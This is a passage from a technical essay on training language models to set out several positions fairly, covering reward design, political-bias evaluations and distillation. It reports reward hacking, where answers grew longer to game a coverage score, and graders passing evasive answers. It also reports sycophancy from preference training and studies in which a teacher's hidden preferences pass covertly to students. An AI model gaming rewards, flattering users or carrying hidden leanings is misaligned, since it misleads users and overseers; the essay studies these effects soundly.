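The comparison does not show that a small trained model represents disagreement better than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was prompted for viewpoints "such as historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented", whereas the references are values, rights and duties. A paragraph on the history of lying to friends would follow that prompt but match none of the references. The trained model had seen thousands of lists like the references. On the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, whose reference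 views come from people, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained model.

The absolute numbers also depend heavily on the checking model. Fu and colleagues first counted a reference as covered if its probability was above about 0.33. By that measure, their trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model covered 88 percent of references on lists of five. When they raised the cutoff to 0.5 and tried two other checking models, the figure was 32 percent with one and 76 percent with the other. The trained models still beat explicit prompting every time. They did not always beat Modular Pluralism, which combines the outputs of several community-specific models, although Fu and colleagues claim that they did. With the stricter checker and lists of ten, the 3-billion-parameter model's average score was 25.8 and Modular Pluralism's was 26.0.

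The ablations, experiments that remove parts of the method, are more informative about rewards. On lists of five, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 with the full method, 39.4 without one-to-one matching, 42.0 without the fine-tuned similarity model and 30.1 without either. A crude scorer therefore lowers performance substantially, even if the rest of the training is the same.

Removing the uniqueness term lowered the coverage score only slightly, from 54.6 to 53.9, but answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, whereas their length levelled off with the term in place. Fu and colleagues interpret the growth as reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving the answers. This is plausible, because a longer list has more chances to match a reference and the coverage term does not penalize items that fail to match. Too much weight on uniqueness reduced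 coverage, which fell to 43.7 when the two terms had equal weight.

The paper's tables compare prompted models with models that had SFT followed by RL. None includes a model that had only SFT, so the rise from 21.0 to 47.2 cannot be credited to RL alone. The 16,000 demonstrations, written by a larger model, had already taught the format and typical content of the reference lists. Coverage in the summaries kept rising during the RL stage, which suggests that RL added something. The ablations also suggest this, if all four versions began from the same SFT model. But a crude reward can make a model worse than it was after SFT, so the 24-point gap between the best and worst scorers doesn't measure how much a good reward improves on SFT.

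### What the reward leaves out

Suppose the reference list for compulsory voting contained the three positions from the earlier example. With full format marks, the stepped reward would be:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| voluntary voting only | 1.1 |
| three positions, equal thirds | 2.0 |
| three positions, correctly weighted at 60/30/10 | 2.0 |
| three positions, wrongly weighted at 10/30/60 | 2.0 |
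| three positions plus two invented ones | 2.0 |

OP-GRPO would teach a model to stop giving the one-sided answer, which is a real achievement. But GRPO cannot distinguish among the other four answers, since they all earn the same reward and the formula does not include prevalence.

Inventing positions carries no penalty because uniqueness measures only whether the listed perspectives differ from one another. A model that is unsure whether anybody holds a view can list it for a possible match without risking a lower score. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* found that partial credit creates the same incentive to guess. A developer could subtract points for each perspective that matches no reference, but this would also penalize real views missing from the reference list.

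How often that would happen depends on the lists. Fu and colleagues call them "human reference perspectives", but GPT-4 wrote most of them and Qwen3-14B filled the gaps. There is decent evidence that the GPT-4 entries are sensible. Sorensen and colleagues had three annotators check a tenth of the data, and all three rated the entry good in 91 percent of cases. Another study of 613 people from varied backgrounds found no significant differences between groups in how they judged the entries. The evidence that the lists are complete is weaker. Annotators suggested a missing value, right or duty only 0.35 percent of the time, but approving an entry takes much less effort than thinking of a missing one.

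A more basic difficulty is that values, rights and duties are considerations, not positions that people hold. One sample answer from a trained model discusses playing video games when there is no work to do. It lists ten perspectives, including happiness, productivity, a right to privacy and a duty to contribute to society, and gives each about one sentence in the summary. A reader learns what might count for or against playing games, but not which conclusions people reach or how many reach each one. On compulsory voting, a model trained like this might well list autonomy, fairness and civic duty without mentioning fines.

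These faults are specific to OP-GRPO's reward, not inherent to RL. A developer with survey data could score the shares an answer states, much as a proper scoring rule scores probabilities, and could use positions rather than considerations as references. This would require the same expert knowledge that makes good demonstrations expensive, but once someone has written it down, a scorer can apply it to any number of answers.

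### How developers reward even-handedness

Anthropic has used rewards to train for political even-handedness since early 2024. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) calls the method character training, in which reinforcement learning rewards answers that come closer to a set of written traits. One trait is avoiding strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree. Another is answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Anthropic's 2026 statement on elections again describes rewarding answers that reflect chosen values and traits.

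Written traits avoid the need for a reference list on every topic, but they depend more on the scorer's judgment, and Anthropic doesn't describe the scorer. They also give little guidance on how much weight each view should get. An answer that splits evenly between three views on compulsory voting reveals no political leaning, so it fits both traits as well as the weighted answer does.

Anthropic tested the outcome with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair approaching one topic from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent and Sonnet 4.5 itself 94, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97, Grok 4 96, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. These scores are weak evidence about the effect of RL, because the Claude models had standing instructions to be even-handed while GPT-5 and Gemini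 had none, and Anthropic reports that such instructions can make a noticeable difference. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of test. Phan and colleagues, who also used paired requests, gave leading models far lower scores.

The grader matters too. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, it sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. This mistake inflates test scores. If the same grader supplied rewards, RL would make evasive answers more common, because they would be an easy way to earn a good mark.

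OpenAI has published its measure of bias but not its training method. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the measure, which uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, written with different political slants. GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower than earlier models, and that strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

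Penalising refusals is sensible, since a reward for neutrality alone would favour them. The penalty for uneven coverage is harder to get right. Under OpenAI's own Model Spec, a correct answer about a 90/10 split has to cover one side more than the other. A strict grader might penalise this as bias, and a model trained on its scores would learn to give both sides equal space.

Governments can influence which standards developers choose. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that a US executive order on "woke AI" requires chatbots to be free of political bias if their makers do business with the government. By Axios's reading, the order defines bias in a way that leans towards the government's own position on contentious issues, including diversity programmes. A developer could build that definition into a reward as easily as any other.

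### Whether preference training narrows the range of views

Most of the reinforcement learning (RL) that shapes assistants rewards answers that people like and does not explicitly aim to cover a range of positions. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. This may favour the majority's view, though the earlier comparisons of assistant and pretrained models gave mixed evidence.

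More recent direct evidence is thin. In 2026, a peer reviewer of *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* was convinced by its experiments that preference training tends to produce asymmetric sycophancy. Sycophancy is agreeing with users to please them, and "asymmetric" presumably means that models do this more for some views than for others. This would distort the range of views, but a second-hand summary is weak support for the claim.

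A small calculation shows how the narrowing could happen. Suppose raters split 60/30/10 on compulsory voting, with 60% favoring voluntary voting. Each rater gives 1 to an essay for their own position, 0 to an essay for another position, and 0.9 to the weighted answer. The weighted answer then averages 0.9, and the essay for voluntary voting averages 0.6. But if raters see the two side by side and always pick the one they like more, the essay wins 60 to 40, because the votes record which answer each rater prefers but not that the majority prefers the essay by only 0.1.

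Real raters are less consistent. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / ( 1 + exp( −β · (u_A − u_B) ) )

where u_A and u_B are the rater's ratings of the two answers and β sets how reliably the rater picks the better-liked one. (This β is unrelated to the price of the KL penalty.) With β at 1, the weighted answer gets about 57 percent of the votes. With β at 20, it gets only about 47 percent and loses.

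Earlier theoretical work found that when users have different preferences, the loss in average satisfaction from RLHF can grow exponentially with β. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse the case where training clips the rewards and conclude, more mildly, that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". But average satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an answer covers the range of views. In the example, an answer that leaves out payments displeases at most a tenth of the raters, so it can score well on average and still fail the Overton aim.

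How the weighted answer fares depends on how much people mind reading the other side's case. The readers in the study by Stray and colleagues did not seem to mind much. If raters generally feel the same way, preference training need not favour one-sided answers, but developers would have to record how strongly raters prefer an answer as well as which one they choose.

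## The case that the teacher's signal matters most

On the third view, the information each training token carries matters more than whether the model learns from imitation or reward. Demonstrations and rewards both leave out much of what a model could learn from an answer. A demonstration shows one acceptable next token at each point but not which others would have been acceptable. A reward doesn't show which parts of the answer earned it.

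The richest source of such information is usually another model. In distillation, a teacher model supplies text, probabilities or scores, and a student model learns from them. The teacher is often larger, but it can also be the same size and better trained.

### Four signals compared

Suppose a teacher writes essays on compulsory voting that each argue for one position. After the words "The law should", it gives "leave" (citizens free to stay at home) a probability of 0.55, "fine" (those who do) 0.44 and "jail" (them) 0.01. These numbers are invented and ignore every other word. A student could learn from this teacher in three ways, or it could learn from a scorer without any teacher:

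| Signal | Who writes the text | What the student receives after "The law should" |
|---|---|---|
| teacher's sampled text | teacher | one word, such as "fine" |
| teacher's full probabilities | usually the teacher | 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01 |
| teacher's scores on the student's text | student | the teacher's probability for the word the student chose |
| one reward per answer | student | nothing specific to this word |

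Training is on-policy when the student writes the text during training, and off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere.

Ordinary SFT on a teacher's sampled text is also a form of distillation. At a given point in the text, let T(v) be the teacher's probability for token v and S(v) the student's. Distillation with full probabilities reduces KL(T ‖ S), which differs from the cross-entropy only by an amount that training can't change. The cross-entropy is the average of −log S(v) over tokens drawn from the teacher. A developer who has only the teacher's text can estimate this average at each point from the single token the teacher drew, and the sum of these estimates over an answer is exactly the SFT loss. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes SFT on a teacher's text as off-policy distillation with sampled tokens.

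The two signals have the same target, but single essays are noisier than full probabilities. If the student starts with a third on each word, the correct upward push on "leave" is 0.55 − 0.33 = 0.22. A single essay gives a push of +0.67 if it says "leave" and −0.33 if it doesn't. These pushes average 0.22, but it takes about 100 essays to estimate the teacher's 55 percent with a typical error of five percentage points. The full probabilities give that figure directly. This agrees with the survey experiment by Suh and colleagues, in which 100 single answers per question worked almost as well as the shares themselves. So a developer who can't get a teacher's probabilities, which is common with commercial models, can partly make up for it with more text.

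### Scoring the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher computes its own probability for each token. The cheapest version scores only the tokens that the student chose:

score of token yₜ = log T(yₜ) − log S(yₜ)

Training makes a token more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the student writes "about nine in ten scholars would keep voting voluntary". The student gave "nine" a probability of 0.30, and the teacher gives it 0.02, so its score is log(0.02/0.30), or about −2.7. Tokens on which the two models agree score close to zero, so nearly all of the correction applies to the wrong figure. GRPO would have lowered the probability of the whole answer, or done nothing if the scorer missed the mistake.

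On-policy distillation is also a form of RL, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show. Let p be the student, p₀ the model it started from and p* the teacher. On-policy distillation increases the average of log p*(y) − log p(y) over the student's answers. Adding and subtracting log p₀(y) turns this into

(average of log( p*(y) / p₀(y) )) − KL(p ‖ p₀)

On-policy distillation uses the RL objective from the first section, with β equal to 1 and a reward for answers to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the starting model did. The reward is a sum of one term per token, so it can guide each token separately. If SFT on a teacher's text is distillation and on-policy distillation is RL, then imitation and reward-based training are less distinct than they seem.

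Yang and colleagues also tried giving this reward more weight than the KL penalty, and report that students could then outperform their teachers in mathematics and coding. The same change would be risky when training a model to divide its support accurately between positions. If the starting model splits 50/50 between two positions and the teacher splits 60/40, doubling the weight on the reward makes the optimal split for the student about 69/31. The extra weight exaggerates the differences between the teacher and the starting model, which is useful for improving a skill but makes the split inaccurate.

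Another variant raises a similar concern. In *On-Policy Delta Distillation*, Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) scored each token by how much the teacher's training in reasoning had raised its probability, and they report better results in mathematics, science and code. In their mathematics data, this change in scoring lowered the score of "perhaps", a word that calibrated answers sometimes need, by 1 or more in 49 percent of its uses. It raised the score of "however" by at least that much in 55 percent of its uses. These figures describe the training signal, not the answers of trained students.

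Experiments by Liu and colleagues count against the simplest version of an argument that advocates of distillation often make, which is based on the amount of information it supplies. The paper cites the company Thinking Machines Lab's argument that RL yields a roughly constant number of bits per answer, whereas distillation yields a number that grows with the answer's length. In nine pairings of teacher and student on mathematics, Liu and colleagues discarded the teacher's scores for all but one randomly chosen token per answer, and the students still improved. Students trained on only the one or two tokens where they differed most from the teacher, about 0.05 percent of the total, usually matched or beat those trained on every token. Some of the best students ended up further from the teacher, measured by reverse KL, than they were before training.

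So, at least in mathematics, which tokens are scored seems to matter more than how many. A few well-placed corrections may be enough to change how a model reasons, especially if it already has most of the skill. They are less likely to teach it how scholars divide on compulsory voting, euthanasia and many other questions, because the split on each question is a separate fact.

### Which way the divergence runs

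The direction of the KL divergence affects what a student does when it can't copy its teacher exactly. KL(teacher ‖ student) is called the forward divergence and KL(student ‖ teacher) the reverse. SFT and most off-policy distillation use the forward divergence, while on-policy distillation usually uses the reverse.

Return to the teacher that gives "leave", "fine" and "jail" 0.55/0.44/0.01. Suppose the student is so limited that it can only commit to one word, at 0.98/0.01/0.01, or spread its probability evenly:

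| Student | KL(teacher ‖ student) | KL(student ‖ teacher) |
|---|---|---|
| commits to "leave" | 1.35 | 0.53 |
| spreads evenly | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The forward divergence is lower for the student that spreads its probability evenly, because the committed student almost rules out "fine", a position that many people hold and that the teacher uses 44 percent of the time. The reverse divergence is lower for the committed student, because spreading gives a third of the probability to "jail", which hardly anybody defends and the teacher almost never uses. A student able to match the teacher would do so under either divergence, since both are then zero.

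Real students aren't limited to two options, but they can still get stuck near one of them. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive the push that each divergence gives to a token's score:

forward: T(v) − S(v)

reverse: S(v) · [ log( T(v) / S(v) ) + KL(S ‖ T) ]

For the committed student, the forward push on "fine" is 0.44 − 0.01, or 0.43. The reverse push is 0.01 × (3.78 + 0.53), or about 0.04, a tenth as strong. The reverse push shrinks further as the student's probability for "fine" falls, so a student that has dropped a position gets little help recovering it. Rewards have the same weakness because their push also shrinks with the student's probability.

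The harm this does to an answer depends on the source of the teacher's uncertainty. If the teacher writes one-sided essays, as here, a student that commits to one option will argue for the same position every time. But if every answer from the teacher sets out all three positions with their shares, its uncertainty at a given token may concern only the wording or which position comes first. A student that commits to one option would then always open with voluntary voting, which is a smaller fault than leaving out fines. It might even keep to the format better than the teacher does.

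### Does it matter who writes the text?

Most studies change the direction of the divergence and the source of the text together, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Piskorz and colleagues varied them separately. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into students of about 1 billion parameters on medical questions, science questions and the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, with three runs of each combination. They also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

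The source of the training text made little difference to the best accuracy. Averaged over the three tasks, the best on-policy setting reached 72 percent and the best off-policy setting 73. Accuracy with the forward divergence stayed between 71 and 73 percent regardless of text source or learning rate, while accuracy with the reverse divergence ranged from 35 to 72 percent and was higher when training used the student's own text. The researchers also tested the popular claim that on-policy training protects a model's other abilities. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the low learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the high one, with modest differences between the two text sources.

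Their closest analogue to keeping several positions open is the share of problems a student solves at least once in ten attempts. On Countdown, students trained on their own text with either divergence did about equally well on a single attempt. With ten attempts, those trained with the forward divergence did clearly better, which suggests they had kept more alternative solutions. However, on-policy text had an advantage on a harder version of the puzzle under both divergences.

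A side experiment by Piskorz and colleagues seems more relevant to contested questions than the arithmetic. They told the teacher to reason in Spanish and checked how often the student then answered in Spanish. In three of the four combinations, the student picked up nearly all of the habit. In the fourth, which used the reverse divergence on the student's own text, the student mostly kept to English. According to them, once the student has begun in English, the teacher gives high probability to English words too, so nothing pushes the student to switch.

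A student that opens with "No. The right to vote includes the right to stay away" might go uncorrected in the same way, because even a teacher that normally writes weighted answers could assign high probability to a one-sided continuation after that opening. The experiment didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason to begin with SFT on weighted answers, so that the student's own openings allow for the other positions.

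The answers in the main experiments averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, and a weighted answer with reasons would usually be longer. On mathematics problems with answers of about 620 tokens, the reverse divergence on the student's own text did best at the low learning rate, but each setting was run only once.

Other comparisons are more consistent about diversity than about accuracy. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that, in a student with 0.6 billion parameters, the forward divergence raised entropy (the spread of the student's probabilities) and the reverse lowered it with every teacher. Training on the student's own text also raised entropy, but only a third to a half as much. On competition mathematics, *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports that training with the forward divergence on the student's own text collapsed, and that the reverse was the most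 stable choice. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites matched comparisons on mathematics in which the reverse was 2.45 points more accurate on average, but warns that the reverse can sometimes raise entropy. The worked example therefore shows the usual tendency, which has exceptions.

Combining the forward and reverse divergences may suit contested questions better than using either alone. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) finds that the reverse divergence fails to pass on a teacher's uncertainty at tokens where several continuations are plausible. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, describes a remedy that keeps the reverse divergence everywhere and adds the forward one only at those tokens. In the essays on voting, this would preserve the choice between "leave" and "fine" without adding noise where the next word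 is obvious.

A teacher's signal can also preserve less diversity than a plain reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a toy example with 100 possible actions, half of them rewarded, in two separate groups of equal value. The teacher was the student itself, shown one of its own correct answers. The student collapsed onto whichever rewarded group it had slightly favoured at the start, because that group supplied more of the correct answers it then learned from. GRPO with any positive KL penalty kept both groups. A detailed signal therefore doesn't help preserve a minority position if the teacher no longer produces it.

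### Learning where to stay uncertain

Some of the best evidence that the teacher's signal matters in its own right comes from *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether correct solutions are what students learn from on-policy distillation. It used two students, of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each had one larger teacher made by the same recipe as the student and another that had gone through further RL on mathematics.

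For each student, they picked 7,000 problems that both teachers had solved and 7,000 that both had failed, judging by one attempt at each. They then trained the student with each teacher on each set, and measured average accuracy on six sets of competition problems:

| Student and teacher | Change after problems both teachers failed | Change after problems both solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student, teacher with further RL | +6.1 | +4.4 |
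| 1.5B student, larger teacher | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| 1.7B student, teacher with further RL | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| 1.7B student, larger teacher | +1.2 | +0.2 |

Students of the RL-trained teachers improved even when the teachers had failed every training problem, while students of the larger teachers hardly improved even when the teachers had solved them all. The failed problems may still contain some useful knowledge, because a teacher that fails a problem once might solve it on another attempt. But this can't explain why the problems that the larger teachers had solved helped so little.

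Yang and colleagues argue that part of what the student learns is the teacher's pattern of uncertainty. At most points in a solution the next token is nearly certain, but where the solution could branch, the teacher spreads its probability over several tokens. Entropy, which measures this spread, is 0.74 for the 0.55/0.44/0.01 teacher, 0.11 for the committed student and 1.10 for the evenly spread one. They call the sequence of entropies along an answer its entropy shape, and they measured the correlation between the teacher's and student's shapes on the student's text. In successful runs the correlation rose with accuracy, while in failing runs it started high and soon stopped rising.

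That could be a side effect of learning mathematics, so they also changed the teachers. At every token, they rescaled one teacher's probabilities until its entropy matched another's. Rescaling doesn't change which tokens are more likely than others. For example, it could turn 0.55/0.44/0.01 into about 0.90/0.10/0.00, which lowers the entropy from 0.74 to 0.32 but keeps "leave" first and "fine" second.

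The most telling test with the 1.5-billion-parameter student used a copy of the student as its teacher. An exact copy teaches nothing, because its probabilities already match the student's. The researchers then gave the copy the entropy pattern of the RL-trained teacher, which changed only where the copy was certain and where it was uncertain. The student improved by 2.2 points in 100 training steps, compared with 4.8 points with the RL-trained teacher. When the researchers instead gave successful teachers a less useful entropy pattern, those teachers still produced most of their gains. These results suggest that a student learns both from which tokens a teacher makes more likely and from where the teacher is uncertain.

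This is encouraging for contested questions, where knowing when to stay open is much of the task. But correlation ignores the overall level of uncertainty. A student whose entropy was always half the teacher's would correlate perfectly with it, yet its split between positions could still be far too lopsided. Similarly, the rescaling example keeps the order of the positions while moving the split from 55/44 to 90/10. In mathematics the pattern of uncertainty seemed to matter more than its level, but calibrated weights on positions would require both to be right.

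The results also don't show that a teacher can replace rewards. Both successful teachers in the table owed their advantage to RL, and the smaller student's teacher was that same student after more RL, so distillation passed on gains that came from rewards. The results do help with choosing a teacher. Across ten pairings, a teacher's performance on the competition problems had almost no correlation with its student's improvement, while a low initial correlation between the entropy shapes predicted improvement well. The sample was small and covered only mathematics, and no teacher had more than 8 billion parameters.

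### Whether a teacher's leanings pass to the student

If a teacher's probabilities carry so much information, some of it may be unwelcome. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. According to later work, they told a teacher that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student on the lists. The student then said "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

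Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that it occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only at certain sizes of the added LoRA matrices, and not when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the instructions before the question. One student mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers, up from 9 percent, with the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent with none.

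Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute both limits. They found the effect after training all the parameters, and between models with different starting points, training data and designs, though it was much weaker between different models. When teacher and student started from the same small model, 97 percent of the students that learned from number lists picked up more of the preference than any comparison student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and saw their data in a different order, 19 percent did, typically by less than one point.

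Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments matter more for distillation in practice. They let students continue ordinary text, removed any text that mentioned the animal, and trained the students on the teacher's full probabilities. The teacher's preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, with less training than the number lists had needed. Much of it passed through the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, which were in the signal even though the text never mentioned the animal. Anyone who checks only the text of a distillation set would miss this. Full probabilities are a richer signal, but they convey a teacher's leanings along with its knowledge.

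In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested single tokens, studied preferences closer to political positions than a favourite animal is. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers, and trained teachers to side with one group or the other. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. Students from three model families learned from these answers alone.

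When the students later answered the survey questions, students whose teachers were on one side agreed with that side more than students whose teachers were on the other. This held for every test set, every pair of groups and every student family, though the size of the difference varied. It also held on survey questions that were not used to train the teachers. A developer who uses a model to write demonstrations on mathematics could therefore shift a student's politics without including any political questions.

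It is unclear how large the shift would be in practice. Liu and colleagues deliberately gave their teachers strong and opposite leanings, compared the two sets of students with each other rather than with a neutral model, and used a multiple-choice test. Their result shows that one-sidedness can pass through unrelated answers, but not that balance can. A teacher may lean consistently across thousands of answers, whereas a model has to know what three positions are before it can set them out fairly.

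### From mathematics to contested questions

Except for the studies of leanings, the distillation experiments in this section used tasks such as mathematics, science, medicine and code. A student model that loses one of two methods for solving an equation can still get the right answer with the other. A question about compulsory voting has no single right answer, so a student that loses one of two perspectives leaves out part of what the reader asked for. Training can therefore improve accuracy in mathematics even if it would make multi-perspective answers worse.

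It is reasonable to infer that a teacher which keeps several positions open would pass this on to its student, because the derivations don't depend on the subject and the entropy experiments show that students can learn where to stay uncertain. But there seems to be no published experiment that distils a teacher's weighted answers and then checks the student's shares on new questions. The closest is the SFT stage of OP-GRPO in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, which distilled a larger model's sampled text, but the paper doesn't report the effect of that stage separately.

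Work on a related problem is less reassuring. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) trained teachers to rely less on biases in their data and tested whether their students inherited the improvement. The students generally agreed with their teachers on familiar kinds of input but often diverged on unfamiliar ones, and when a teacher kept some bias, its student sometimes had more.

A developer could test the inference without a stronger model by using the student itself as the teacher, with survey results in its prompt that list every position on a question and its share of expert support. The teacher would then give a higher probability to "six in ten" after "about" because of survey results the student doesn't have, and training would have to move that knowledge into the student's parameters. Listing every position should also avoid the collapse in the toy example, where the teacher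 was given only one good answer. Testing the student on questions whose surveys played no part in its training would show whether it still gives sensible shares or has only memorised the figures.

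## What rewards add to demonstrations

A developer who has no suitable teacher model must start from human judgments, usually training on demonstrations first and rewards afterwards. The main results in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, like those of many studies, don't show how much each stage contributes. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) reported the stages separately in *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL*. Their team at Google DeepMind and Google trained one model in several ways on the same small set of answers to contested questions.

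### Three hundred rated answers

The team aimed for a neutral point of view, adapted from Wikipedia's policy of describing disputes without joining them. They took 89 topics, such as the death penalty and the minimum wage, from existing lists of controversial issues, leaving out those with a scientific consensus. The dataset has 300 entries, each with a question, an answer of one or two paragraphs, a list of sources and a neutrality score from 0 to 5.

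The four people who wrote the answers were an atheist, a Catholic, a Jew and a Muslim, living in Brazil, France and the United States. All were between 20 and 40 and had similar incomes. For a neutral answer, a writer researched the topic, sometimes by asking relatives or friends with radically different views, and wrote a draft. Usually two colleagues then pointed out missing arguments and loaded words, and the writer revised the draft until they approved it. Answers generally went through one to three rounds. Some needed as many as five, and the team later began dropping answers that colleagues had not approved after two rounds.

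Writers took one to two hours to research and write first drafts of three neutral answers. At that rate, drafting the 172 answers that annotators later rated neutral would have taken about 60 to 115 hours, before any criticism or revision. Every writer also reported distress and a loss of motivation at some point. The researchers tentatively attribute this to the strain of arguing for positions the writers rejected.

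The writers also produced deliberately biased answers, alternating between views they shared and views they didn't. These answers took much less time to write, and the writers enjoyed writing them. This is a practical argument for rewards, because training with rewards can use bad answers.

Ten outside annotators and four in-house experts scored the answers. Three to five people scored each one, and 90 percent of their scores were within one point of the average. An average of 3 or more counted as neutral, and 132 answers averaged at least 4. On lowering the American drinking age, an answer that only complained about the law scored 0. One that plainly gave each side's case scored 4, and a fuller one that mentioned alcohol's effects on the developing brain and the rights Americans gain at 18 scored 4.33.

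### One model, several kinds of training

They trained an assistant with about 20 billion parameters. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model was PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023.

SFT used only the 132 answers that scored at least 4, while the reward model learned from all 300 answers and their scores. The researchers tried SFT alone and SFT followed by RL, once with LoRA and once updating all the parameters. They also tried LoRA-based RL without SFT, and best-of-10 selection, in which the untrained model writes ten answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

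To test performance on the trained topics, the researchers put each topic into ten question templates, such as "Tell me more about [topic]" and "Are you against [topic]?" This made 890 questions, none of which was in the training set. A larger language model judged whether each answer was neutral. Language models also judged whether it had supporting details, such as facts and examples, and whether it oversimplified. The researchers then repeated the test with an added instruction that defined a neutral point of view and asked for an answer in that style. The table gives percentages of answers on the trained topics. Lower is better for oversimplification.

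| Training | Neutral | Detailed | Over-simplified | Neutral, with instruction | Detailed, with instruction | Over-simplified, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39.66 | 56.40 | 36.63 | 80.56 | 36.85 | 58.20 |
| none, best of 10 | 53.71 | 60.45 | 23.71 | 87.08 | 69.78 | 15.84 |
| RL only (LoRA) | 48.54 | 61.46 | 27.53 | 83.60 | 44.38 | 27.30 |
| SFT (LoRA) | 91.80 | 51.46 | 37.30 | 96.85 | 58.31 | 31.24 |
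| SFT, then RL (LoRA) | 93.60 | 68.65 | 12.47 | 98.99 | 84.94 | 8.31 |
| SFT (all parameters) | 89.89 | 78.09 | 34.49 | 94.94 | 80.00 | 42.25 |
| SFT, then RL (all parameters) | 93.25 | 77.34 | 34.77 | 96.83 | 84.05 | 37.75 |

Without the instruction, the demonstrations account for nearly all of the gain in neutrality. SFT with LoRA raised the share of neutral answers by 52 percentage points, and RL then added 1.8 points, or 16 answers out of 890. A difference that small could be chance. RL without SFT raised the share by only 9 points.

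Rewards improved the quality of the answers much more than demonstrations did. SFT with LoRA barely changed oversimplification and slightly reduced the share of answers with supporting detail. RL then raised that share from 51 to 69 percent and cut oversimplification from 37 to 12 percent.

The added instruction doubled the untrained model's share of neutral answers, but it also made the answers less detailed and more oversimplified. The combination of instruction, SFT and RL did best on all three measures. Adding RL to the instruction and SFT raised neutrality from 96.85 to 98.99 percent, a statistically significant gain that removed about two-thirds of the failures that remained after SFT.

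### Why RL improved quality more than neutrality

SFT treats all of its demonstrations alike. The plain answer on the drinking age and the fuller one both scored at least 4, so both were demonstrations, and a model that imitates them well will produce each kind of answer as often as it occurs in the training data. A reward model can score the fuller answer higher, and RL then makes such answers more common. Hoffmann and colleagues found that, on detail and oversimplification, their best model's answers matched human answers that scored 4.75 or more, which puts them near the top of the demonstrations. The reward model was trained only on neutrality scores, but annotators tended to give detailed answers higher neutrality scores.

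The paper prints three models' answers to five randomly drawn questions. A stock sentence beginning "Ultimately, the decision" appears in none of the untrained model's answers, four of the five from the model with SFT alone, and two of the five from the model with SFT and RL. The sample is tiny, but it fits the worry that imitation teaches the form of a balanced answer more readily than its substance. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), which trained small Llama models to argue about scientific questions, gives a similar reason for following SFT with RL, which is that SFT alone limits a model to its teacher's quality and tends to produce reasoning that is correct in form but shallow.

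The results from training all the parameters complicate this explanation. SFT alone on the same 132 answers produced supporting detail 78 percent of the time, more than SFT and RL together did with LoRA. Adding RL changed the rates of detail and oversimplification by less than a point each, except when the added instruction was present. So on the trained topics, a model with more flexibility to imitate the demonstrations could supply the detail without any reward, although much of this advantage disappeared on untrained topics.

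The evidence that rewards help is clearer for oversimplification. It fell sharply in every LoRA run that used the reward model, including best-of-10 selection, whereas SFT alone never brought it below 31 percent. Training all the parameters with RL did not reduce it much either. The researchers think those models overfitted the dataset, which is plausible with only 300 examples.

### How far to trust the comparison

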